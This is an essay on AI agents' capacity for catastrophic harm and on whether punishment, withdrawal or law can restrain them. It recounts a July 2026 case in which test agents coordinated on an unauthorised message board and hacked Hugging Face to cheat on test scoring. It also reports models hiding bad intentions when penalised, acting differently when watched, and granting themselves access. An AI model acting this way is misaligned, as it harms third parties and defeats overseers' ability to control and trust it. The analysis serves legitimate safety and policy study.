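Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause a catastrophe but lacked the ability. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe either. AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) have broken into other organisations' computers, but the known damage was limited. Whether an AI system could do irreparable harm depends on its skill, its speed, how many copies of it are running and which real systems it can get into.

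### Skill, speed, copies and access

Much of the recent evidence about skill concerns hacking. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run without human help. Their safeguards were disabled, however, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start. As recently as April, the institute had announced the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

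Someone who breaks into a company's network might steal its data or halt its work, but a society can recover from that, so this is not catastrophic reach. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for greater abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A society would find it much harder to recover if many of those systems failed at once.

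An intruder's speed matters relative to how quickly people can respond. If a company takes three days to notice an intruder, it can still interrupt one who needs a week, but not one who needs a day. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that when OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, OpenAI's employees did not know about it for several days.

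Unlike a human burglar, an AI model can work in many places at once. The model is stored as numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run as many copies as their computers can handle. Many attempts can make up for modest skill. If one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. But copies of one model may all overlook the same opening, so their attempts are not fully independent and the real figure would be lower.

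None of this matters much if the system has no access to anything important. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) names public utilities, hospitals, financial firms and communications systems among the targets that more capable AI could put at greater risk. People can limit access by deciding which systems to connect an AI agent to, but agents have also gained access that nobody gave them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said their models hacked real systems during tests.

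### How a rogue AI could arise

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio calls an AI system potentially rogue if it acts autonomously and could behave in ways that are catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. He explains why such a system might do great harm, though it might never do any.

His argument, from 2023, starts from two hypotheses. One is that human brains are biological machines, so people could in principle build a machine as intelligent as a human. The other is that a computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass us, partly because it could copy itself onto any computer it had access to and pool what all the copies learned. If both are true, somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals of its own. Bengio considers such a system potentially rogue unless its goals reliably include the well-being of humanity. He describes several ways in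 which one might come about:

- Somebody builds it on purpose. A publicly available recipe for a rogue AI could give the means to the few people who would like to kill much of humanity.
- A goal that people set leads to a harmful subgoal. A military system with orders to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure might come to treat human beings as obstacles.
- The system finds a way to cheat for its reward. Keeping the reward coming could then matter more to it than any rule people had tried to give it.
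- Competition favours dangerous systems. Companies and armies keep the AI systems that perform best, and these may be the more autonomous ones and the better deceivers.

Bengio compares a misaligned AI system to a corporation that pollutes because the fine is smaller than the profit. This is Becker's rule from the offender's side. Societies have lived with many such corporations, and with the survival instinct that evolution gave every animal. Bengio thinks they could live with that instinct because no single animal has massive destructive power, and he warns against giving it to a superintelligent machine.

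He accepts that a system able to cause a catastrophe may not do so, and that researchers may learn to align such systems well. But he argues that they have not yet learned how, and that a slight misalignment could do more damage as the gap in power between AI and people grows. He also wrote that language models at the time had little or no agency. By July 2026, OpenAI was running agents that could work for days, and some of them pursued subgoals and tried to cheat much as he had described.

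### Who counts as one agent

The argument about catastrophic reach concerns one agent acting once. When the agent is a person, it is usually obvious who that is, but for an AI system "one agent" could mean a single running copy of a model, the weights that all the copies share, or a group of copies working together.

Suppose a shop employs ten cashiers and one steals from the till whenever the camera is off. The other nine may notice and report it, and the shop can dismiss the thief and carry on. Now suppose the shop replaces all ten cashiers with copies of one AI model that would also steal when the camera is off. There is no honest colleague who might report the theft, and switching off one copy leaves nine that would steal under the same conditions.

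The copies' failures are correlated, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The table compares two extreme cases. In one, each of 1,000 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of joining an attack. In the other, a model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would make all 1,000 of its copies join. Without the flaw, none would join.

| | 1,000 independent people | 1,000 copies of one model |
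|---|---|---|
| Average number who join | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one joins | over 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that more than half join | practically zero | 1% |

Ten attackers among 1,000 people face 990 others who might stop them. /Twi's neighbours could kill him because they vastly outnumbered him and did not take his side. If an AI model has the flaw, its copies have it too, so there is no law-abiding majority among them.

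Correlation can also reduce the danger. If a single attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe, the 1,000 independent people are far more dangerous than the copies, because at least one person is almost certain to attack. The copies are more dangerous when an attack needs many participants, or when safety depends on the others restraining an offender.

Real copies lie between the two extremes, because they receive different instructions and face different situations. A model in wide use also faces far more situations than any one person. If a flaw appears in only one situation in a million, someone who makes 100 decisions a day would encounter it about once in 27 years, while a model that handles ten million requests a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

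Copies of an AI agent can also help each other. A human attacker would have to look for helpers, but an agent surrounded by copies of itself might find hundreds within hours.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access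 to its records but did not pay them.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Merton would have called this "innovation", because the agents kept the goal and dropped the approved means.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, a news article about the company's findings, reports that agents had begun communicating without permission in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but according to Axios, the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July the company accidentally cleared the agents' message board while responding to a security incident. The response team did not know the board existed. By 8 July agents had set up a new one. Clearing the board deleted the messages,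 but OpenAI was still running the same model on tasks that gave it a reason to cheat.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent joined it. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

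This looks much more like the copies in the table than like the independent people, but shared weights are only part of the explanation. The 533 agents were not a random sample, because they were already using a forbidden message board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part. Many of those on the board had the same kind of impossible task. They also influenced each other, and OpenAI lists adopting one another's goals among the causes. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in too, so a second model did not provide the missing restraint, although both models came from the same developer.

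The agents on the message board even had norms of a kind. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work, and some acted as recruiters, pressing others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the "collective". Agents used this social pressure to get others to help them cheat, whereas a Ju/'hoan camp used it to restrain people who broke its rules.

The investigators had over a thousand transcripts to study, many of them extremely long, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. They did not catch the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them about an attack that other copies of it had taken part in.

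Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, reports that the company found unauthorised access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but no sign that anyone had altered its public models. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The breach was serious, but both companies survived it and could investigate. OpenAI tightened its controls and delayed releasing its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

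### A warning shot, or a test that got out of hand

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward did not think the agents had run amok. He told Stokel-Walker that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it", and that its solution was to cheat. In Muncaster's article, the security specialist Cris Thomas blamed the people who designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and let the experiment continue after the warning signs.

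Woodward is right that nothing in the published evidence points to a rebellion. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. But the models also went beyond their instructions, which limited them to one method. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as it does not imply that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

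The two readings suggest different remedies. If the agents were trying too hard to finish an assigned task, developers can avoid setting impossible tasks, or give agents an acceptable way to stop and report that they are stuck. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its account of what went wrong. On Thomas's reading, the law can also still punish somebody, because people and companies can pay fines even if an AI agent cannot. This leaves open whether agents themselves would respond to a threatened penalty.

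Whether the agents rebelled matters less for the argument about catastrophic reach. They were misaligned either way, because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face accepted what they did. It does little to help a company whose servers are under attack to know that the attacker was only trying to get a better test score. Bengio's military system would not have to rebel either, since it would be carrying out its orders in a way nobody wanted.

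A warning shot is useful only if it does limited harm and people act on it. OpenAI acted on this one, but only after missing smaller warnings in May and June. The incident therefore somewhat supports the hope that lesser offences will come first and give people time to learn. But it does not show that the agents would have stopped short of something worse. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. The agents attacked a company that hosts datasets because they thought it held what they wanted, and in another test the same reasoning might have led them to a more dangerous target.

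### Withdrawing every copy

By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated the main model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. A developer that holds all the copies of a model can stop them all at once. It can also retrain the model so that every new copy starts from the corrected version. No society can do either with people. The police can arrest a robber, but they can't find and detain everyone who would have done the same in the robber's place, and reforming one robber doesn't reform the others.

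This makes removal much more effective against AI systems than against people. If each of 1,000 copies would have committed ten more offences, withdrawing the model after one copy's first offence would prevent almost 10,000. But removal, like prison, comes too late if the first offence is the catastrophe.

Even after a smaller offence, a developer may find it hard to withdraw a model. OpenAI had never intended to release the main model in the July incident, so it had no customers to disappoint. It did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still publicly available in late August. A company would lose much more by giving up a product that many people rely on, and it might hesitate.

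Retraining can also go wrong. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have reinforced the behaviour behind the incident. Training changes the weights that all copies share, so it can spread flaws as well as corrections to every copy.

Withdrawing a model also leaves the effects of its actions in place. Axios reported that on 19 July a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to give itself new administrator access at OpenAI. Switching off the earlier agents would not have prevented this unless someone had also found and removed that material.

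Above all, the developer has to control every copy. If a thief stole the weights, or a model copied itself to other computers, deactivating the original would leave the other copies running. Some developers deliberately give up this control by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can then remove the file from its website, but not from the computers of people who already have it. Perrigo notes that users can sometimes also remove these models' safeguards.

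In July 2026, observers commonly estimated that downloadable models were three to six months behind the most capable private ones. If that gap holds, an ability that only a few companies' models have in July will be available to download by about January 2027. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in its private model can withdraw it, but equally capable models that nobody can withdraw may be published within six months.

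Publishing weights has benefits too. Hugging Face used open-source models to contain and investigate the July attack, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that every defender needs broad access to AI. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging the US government not to ban models with published weights, and OpenAI and Google signed later. Access to many different models might also reduce correlated failure, since a defender could use one that does not share the attacker's flaw.

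These benefits may justify publishing a model that could do only limited harm. If a model might be able to cause a catastrophe, a mistake would be much harder to correct. The developer could release a repaired version, but anyone who wanted the dangerous behaviour could keep the old one.

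## Whether the threat of punishment works on AI agents

A developer can withdraw only the copies of a model that it controls. The threat of punishment could in principle also deter copies running on other people's computers, if those copies expected a penalty and wanted to avoid it. Whether it would deter them depends on what an AI agent has to lose.

### What an AI agent has to lose

An AI agent could lose rough equivalents of a human offender's money, liberty, reputation and life. It could also lose its current goals, because its developer can retrain it. Each threat works only on an agent that values what it would lose.

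| What others could take | What the agent would have to value | How the threat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Money, such as its budget or a deposit | The money, or something it needs money for | Its task needs no more money |
| Access to tools, networks or customers | Work that depends on that access | It finds another way in |
| Reputation | Future dealings with those who hear of the offence | It returns under a new name |
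| Continued operation | Staying in operation, or finishing a task | Another copy can finish the task |
| Present goals, through retraining | What later versions of it will do | It cares only about the task at hand |

An agent need not want any of these things for their own sake. Suppose a company gives an agent $50,000 to run an online shop for a year. A $20,000 fine in March would leave it less to spend on stock, so it has a reason to avoid the fine even if it has no other use for money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, uses this point to argue that a legal penalty can influence an agent as long as the penalty affects the agent's progress toward its goals and the agent learns of it while working. But an agent with an hour left to work and nothing more to buy would have no reason to avoid the same fine, just as a player in the last round of a repeated game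 has no reason to fear retaliation.

Retraining can work on an agent that does not fear it. When developers penalise a model during training for cheating they catch, they change its weights, whether or not any copy expected the penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists such penalties among the AI counterparts of human fines, along with limits on what an agent may do and whom it may deal with. Training penalties are closer to reform than to deterrence. They threaten only an agent that foresees them and wants to keep its goals, and that agent might respond by behaving well or by hiding its misbehaviour.

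### Penalties as costs

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that AI agents could be easier to deter than people. They consider acts that would be crimes if a person did them, but that no human intended or could reasonably have foreseen. In their main example, a trading agent told to maximise profit discovers that it can make more money by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them, which misleads other traders. Nobody told it to manipulate the market, so there may be no human who is legally guilty. Nerantzi and Sartor do not think the agent deserves blame either, but they argue that a threat could still deter it.

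Critics of Becker's rule object that people often misjudge the gains and penalties they face, and that people have moral rights which limit what a state may do to them for the sake of deterrence. Nerantzi and Sartor think neither objection applies to a machine built to choose whatever scores best, which would treat a penalty as just another drawback to weigh before acting. They call such a machine a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory.

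In their worked example, manipulation is worth 10 units to the agent if nobody detects it and 8 if somebody does, because exposure costs it some reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected value of manipulation is

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

so the agent manipulates the market. With a penalty of 100 for detected manipulation, the expected value falls to

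0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

and honest trading becomes the better choice. Any penalty above 38 would be enough, because 9.6 − 0.2 × 38 = 2.

For the threat of punishment to work, an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, including the chance of detection. It must also value every outcome in a common unit, try to avoid financial losses, and always choose the action with the highest expected value. A trading agent with a profit target may come close to meeting these conditions. But nobody wrote a list of values into the language models behind most current agents, and only experiments can show whether they behave as if they had one.

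Punishment would fail to deter even a perfect *machina economica* in some of the same cases where it fails to deter humans. If the agent expected an act to leave nobody able to punish it, the 20 per cent chance of punishment would fall to zero. With a penalty of 100, it would still manipulate the market if it stood to gain more than about 22 units. Nerantzi and Sartor reject unlimited penalties, partly because a court might penalise an innocent agent by mistake, and partly because breaking a rule is sometimes justified.

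They accept that developers could instead build an agent that rules out illegal actions whatever the gain. They see advantages in treating penalties as costs, because the agent can then weigh business and legal consequences in a single calculation, and because civil law sometimes allows a party to break a contract and pay damages. That approach is sensible for a late delivery, but no business gain could justify an act that might kill millions, so a developer able to build either kind of agent would do better to rule such acts out.

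### Names, deposits and outlawry

To carry out a threat, people need to know which agent to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers how to arrange this, especially for agents without an owner whom a court could pursue. For example, an agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers might keep running for years after its owner died. Maritime law faced a similar problem with ships, which could do great damage while their owners were abroad or hidden behind other companies, so courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating some AI agents similarly, without first deciding whether they are conscious.

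Under one version of the proposal, each agent would have a permanent identity and would have to register before it could trade. It might also have to put up a deposit, which it would forfeit for breaking the rules. The agent would then have something to lose, and others could check its record and refuse to deal with it. For serious offences, the proposal includes a kind of digital outlawry, in which the agent would lose its registration and its access to the most desirable AI models, and other agents would have to refuse it service or risk sanctions themselves. Companies that train such models could help enforce this because they are few and easy to identify.

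In another version, an agent's identity would come from its place in a network of supervisors, colleagues and organisations. If it caused harm, its supervisor and colleagues could face milder penalties for failing to watch it. This would give them a reason to restrain it, as Boston's Operation Ceasefire gave gang members a reason to restrain one another.

Either version fails if an offender can easily start again. People cannot change their bodies or replace everyone who knows them, but an AI agent might copy itself and acquire new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to closing a company to escape its debts and opening another. A register could record which agent created which, so that a bad record followed the copies. But an agent running published weights on stolen computers could stay off the register as long as it did not need to trade with anyone on it. The proposal therefore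 seems best suited to agents that need a long career in the legal economy. The threat of losing a deposit and a career might not deter an agent planning one catastrophic act, because it might not need either afterwards.

It is also unclear whether AI agents would respond to each other's sanctions as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports results from a public goods game in which players could punish each other. The chance to punish raised final-round contributions by about twelve tokens among people, but lowered them slightly among AI agents, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model. The agents tended to punish those who contributed more, which removes much of the incentive to contribute that punishment is meant to create.

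### Agents without human interests

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that penalties designed for humans will work on AI agents. By default, he argues, these agents do not explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term could deter them. They may not care about disgrace either. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". In their view, a penalty deters a robot only if somebody has built that penalty into its calculations.

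The agent running the shop is a partial answer to Kolt, because it has a reason to avoid a fine even if nobody designed it to value money. But that reason comes from its current task and may disappear when the task changes, whereas a human cashier fears prison about as much in any job.

Developers could try to give agents lasting interests of their own, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that cared about its own wealth would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the main ways to stop an agent that goes wrong. Societies already face a version of this problem when a burglar who fears prison runs from the police, but the police can usually catch a burglar. An agent with catastrophic reach might instead protect itself by disabling whoever could punish it, so fear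 of punishment could make it follow minor rules but also give it a motive to commit the worst offence.

Kolt also points out that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence rather than bad motives. Threatening a customer service agent with a fine will not make it more accurate when it misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar situation. Threats also would not stop an agent from causing a catastrophe by mistake.

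### Whom the law should punish

Sarch and Abbott (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider whether courts should convict an AI system itself when it causes harm and no person is criminally responsible. They find the idea more coherent than most lawyers assume. Courts already convict companies, and they convict people of some offences without proof of a guilty mind. Punishing AI might have some general deterrent effect, and it could express society's condemnation of the harm. But they conclude that punishing AI is not justified overall, because it might be costly and would certainly require radical changes to the law. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, and perhaps wider civil liability.

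*AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, compares AI agents to children, who may do something criminal on purpose without being culpable for it. Developers can intervene directly in how an AI agent makes decisions before it does any harm, which is not possible with children. They can, for instance, make the agent count legal penalties against an action. The project would reserve punishment for humans who leave out such a mechanism or carelessly hand their decisions over to an agent.

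Both proposals direct the threat at people, and Sarch and Abbott's would also reach companies. People and companies try to avoid losing money, so we don't need to settle what an AI system values. But a company may have too little money to pay a court judgment, and an agent may have no owner left to punish.

### A town of ten agents

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested punishment in a simulated town with ten AI agents, all running the same Grok model. The agents could talk, work and vote, but also punch, intimidate or steal from each other and set fire to buildings. In the second of four studies, an agent that punched or intimidated another gained Influence, a score that determined its pay.

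That study compared four conditions, running each one five times for three simulated days. In the first, nobody enforced any rules. In the next two, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate penalty. In one of these, proof was uncertain, and its success rate for each type of crime matched that of police in the Australian state of New South Wales. In the other, a record of every action proved any genuine report. In the fourth condition, the system blocked every attempted crime. The researchers told the agents truthfully which rules applied.

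| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 |
| Penalties with uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 |
| Penalties with certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent, Anchor, had a written profile that told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The other nine agents committed about half as many crimes when they faced penalties with uncertain proof, and less than a quarter as many when proof was certain. Judging by the totals, which include Anchor's crimes, penalties either failed to reduce crime or increased it.

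This was a weak test of deterrence, because agents had to go to the police station to report a crime and few did. Penalties followed 17 of the 267 crimes under uncertain proof and 11 of the 260 under certain proof. The third study therefore let agents report crimes from anywhere, in runs of two simulated days, and 57 of the 272 crimes led to a penalty. After 49 of those penalties, the punished agent committed another crime, a median of one simulated hour later. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend. Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

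One explanation is that Anchor's instructions made it immune to the threat. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile told it to seek. But the penalties may also have been too weak. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and that a proven report lost the offender 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, less than the gain. By Becker's rule, a perfectly rational offender would have carried on too. The expected penalty would have outweighed the gain only if agents had reported more than 38 per cent of crimes.

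The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, but one result favours the first. When the researchers switched off the effects of Influence in some runs of the second study, crime did not clearly fall, so Anchor does not seem to have been offending for the points.

The nine other agents are better evidence for deterrence, though they received only three of the 57 penalties in the third study. If the threat restrained them, it did so mostly before they were punished. In that study, they committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. However, the agents under certain proof had also read that a reported crime "is always proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues cannot tell whether the certainty of proof or the statement about it caused the difference. An agent may follow a rule because its instructions mention it, without weighing the penalty.

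In other experiments, AI agents did respond to penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one, *Law in Silico*, in which agents making single decisions committed fewer simulated crimes when they perceived the punishment as more severe.

The results from the town may not apply widely. All the agents ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose as the hardest case because a town of Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier experiment. One agent, which had been instructed to seek conflict, committed most of the crimes, so the studies mainly tested whether punishment could override that instruction. The runs were short, and their results varied greatly. In the second study, when proof was certain, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123. The three researchers had also designed the system that blocked the crimes, so they had an interest in its success, although they registered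 their plans in advance and published every run.

The zero in the table is also less impressive than it looks, because the simulation blocked the four listed commands and so none of them could succeed. Real crimes do not come as a list of commands to block. Anchor made 36 of the 37 blocked attempts, so blocking did not reform it either.

The fourth study bears on whether agents might ostracise offenders. The researchers split the agents among three organisations and, in some runs, let the organisation that ran the town cheat. It allowed 71 crimes by Anchor and penalised innocent agents 55 times on false reports. The victims kept filing complaints, but these had no effect. They could have proposed expelling the cheating organisation's agents, but none did. Two simulated days may have been too short for such a movement to form.

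If nine in ten agents respond to the threat of punishment, a town can have much less ordinary crime. But when one act could destroy the town, its survival still depends on what the tenth agent does, and any developer or user who writes an agent's instructions could create another Anchor.

### Opportunity and fear in the incidents of 2026

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents, most of them from 2026, that involved AI agents outside simulated towns. They compared the incidents with eleven families of criminological theory and found that theories based on opportunity fitted better than theories that depend on fear or attachment.

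In routine activity theory, one of the better-fitting theories, a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory leaves the offender's motives aside, so researchers can apply it to a machine without knowing its motives. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents found exposed login credentials that worked on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had no monitor reading the agents' reasoning, and Hugging Face's security system detected the intrusion but did not alert the staff on call. Both companies could fix these weaknesses to prevent a repeat without learning what the agents valued.

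Theories of social control fitted the agents badly. They hold that people obey rules because of their ties to others and their stake in a conventional life, and the agents had no clear equivalent of either. Classical deterrence theory also did not fit, because Lemieux and Abouzeid found no sign in the record that agents had anticipated punishment. Developers and victims bore the consequences instead.

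The authors describe their work as a plausibility study, meant to assess whether a theory is worth testing in a new field rather than to establish causes. They could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they had no comparable cases in which agents behaved well. These limits particularly affect the evidence on deterrence, because an agent that a threat had successfully restrained would have left no incident to study.

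Some agents did respond to what they were told about rules and observers. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that one of Anthropic's models attacked a real company significantly less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. Another was more willing to admit it might have done harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. The second result suggests that being watched can make a model less candid, but neither shows that the models feared a penalty.

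Criminologists speak of restrictive deterrence when the threat of punishment changes how people offend but does not stop them, as when drug dealers learn to recognise undercover police. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a parallel in experiments where researchers penalised AI models for writing down bad intentions in their reasoning. The models learned to hide the intentions and continued to misbehave. Lemieux and Abouzeid do not claim that training and fear work by the same mechanism. But if penalties teach an agent to conceal its small offences, people lose the warnings that might have led them to stop it before a large one.

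## Law, trade and rival powers as restraints on a powerful AI

Most people live peacefully among millions of strangers without asking about their values. They rely on courts, contracts and police, and on most strangers' own interest in keeping the law. If similar arrangements could restrain powerful AI systems, people might not need to give those systems human values, or to stop the dangerous ones in advance.

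### Shared law instead of shared values

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster, and that even if it were merely neutral about human existence, we would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Robin Hanson called this an unhealthy obsession with the values of foreigners. Our distant ancestors had reason to fear strangers, because they could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who want very different things. Hanson accepts that war and theft are still dangers, but he thinks people prevent them mainly by making commitments and monitoring important acts, and should work on doing both better.

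Hanson has also compared living with AI to choosing a country. Someone who had to emigrate would want a country where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and theft was rare. They would hardly look for a place where everyone was stupid and sickly, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. As long as AIs are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson therefore wants them to be as capable as possible, provided they keep the law. Once they far surpass us, the choice is more like deciding where to retire. Retirees have savings but few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. Hanson thinks people could live well for a long time if the AIs applied the same law to us as to each other.

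Where there are many powerful agents, law can protect even a rich, weak retiree, because it commits all of them to side with the victim of any smaller robbery. This protection is missing from the simple calculation that a powerful AI would gain by robbing a person whenever the property is worth more than the resources needed to take it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. The researcher Katja Grace points out that this calculation imagines one AI facing one person.

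Grace gives two reasons why such a commitment might last even among agents with no sympathy for each other. A would-be robber has to recruit agents who together hold most of the power, and anyone it approaches might report it. A successful robbery would also set a precedent, so those who joined would have to worry about being the next victims.

Neither safeguard requires humans to be strong, but both require power to be spread among many agents, since an agent stronger than all the others combined can prevail without allies. An obvious line between humans and AIs would also weaken the safeguards, because each AI might expect the others to take its side and might regard robbing humans as a special case that put no AI in danger. Hanson and Grace therefore both want humans and AIs to live under the same institutions and to have as many ties with each other as possible.

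The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a poor sign for the first safeguard, because most of the agents active on the message board took part in the attack. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and Grace had in mind a much more varied population.

### Thompson's zinc

The economist Henry Thompson examines what a selfish AI would do in a series of games in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. In the first, a superintelligent AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc, which people own. It can trade for the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can do nothing, or they can pay to take the zinc back and impose a penalty, such as a fine or a limit on the AI's computing power. The AI ranks the outcomes like this:

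unpunished theft > trade > punished theft

People lose H if they let the theft go, and C if they sanction the AI. They will sanction it only if

C < H

Suppose the zinc the AI could steal is worth $100 million. If recovering it and punishing the AI would cost $30 million, people will do both. The AI can foresee this, so it trades for the zinc instead. If recovery and punishment would cost $300 million, people won't pursue the theft, so the AI steals. Thompson notes that societies tolerate some ordinary crime for the same reason.

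A larger harm, H, makes the threat more credible only because the sanction returns the zinc. If the AI has killed a million people, no sanction will bring them back. People then suffer H whether or not they punish the AI, and punishing it adds C to their losses. States still punish murderers, partly to deter other people from murder, and a society that survived might punish an AI to deter other AIs.

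Thompson then makes people weaker in three steps. In the first, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move part of their zinc production there. The AI can now also skim, which means taking little enough that people choose to stay. Let S be what it gains by taking everything in one round, T what it gains per round by skimming, and s what it gains per round after people have left. Skimming is the better choice if

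T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here δ is the discount factor, as in the public goods game. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 400 to it and stealing is worth 190.

In the second step people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates the rest or all the AIs collude. The same inequality applies, but for a different reason. People who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more, so the AI's later income falls even though nobody has left. A patient AI would therefore tax people instead of taking everything they have. Thompson calls such an AI a "rational autocrat" and suggests that it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would produce more.

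In the last step the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on, since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. The AI can then either ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they will produce later. If trade would be worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people would be worth 30, it pays in advance as long as it values a later gain at least 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. Thompson adapts this idea from a model of how people dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

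He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

This usefully corrects the assumption that a powerful, misaligned AI would necessarily destroy us. But some outcomes that Thompson counts as avoiding catastrophe are still terrible. The AI that skims and the AI that taxes both take people's zinc and give nothing in return. He accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which the AI would feed and educate people only to the extent that doing so raised their output. Permanent slavery would arguably count as terminal harm in Bostrom's sense.

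The argument also depends on T being larger than s. Suppose the AI could run the mines itself after seizing them and gain 50 a round. Stealing would then bring it 100 at once and 50 in every later round. Skimming would bring only 40 a round, so it would be the worse choice however patient the AI was.

### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from the fact that, under present law, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A capable AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect this even if it behaves well, so the threat of punishment does little to deter it. They model the result as a game in which humans and AIs can each either attack, by trying to disable the other side permanently, or leave it alone.

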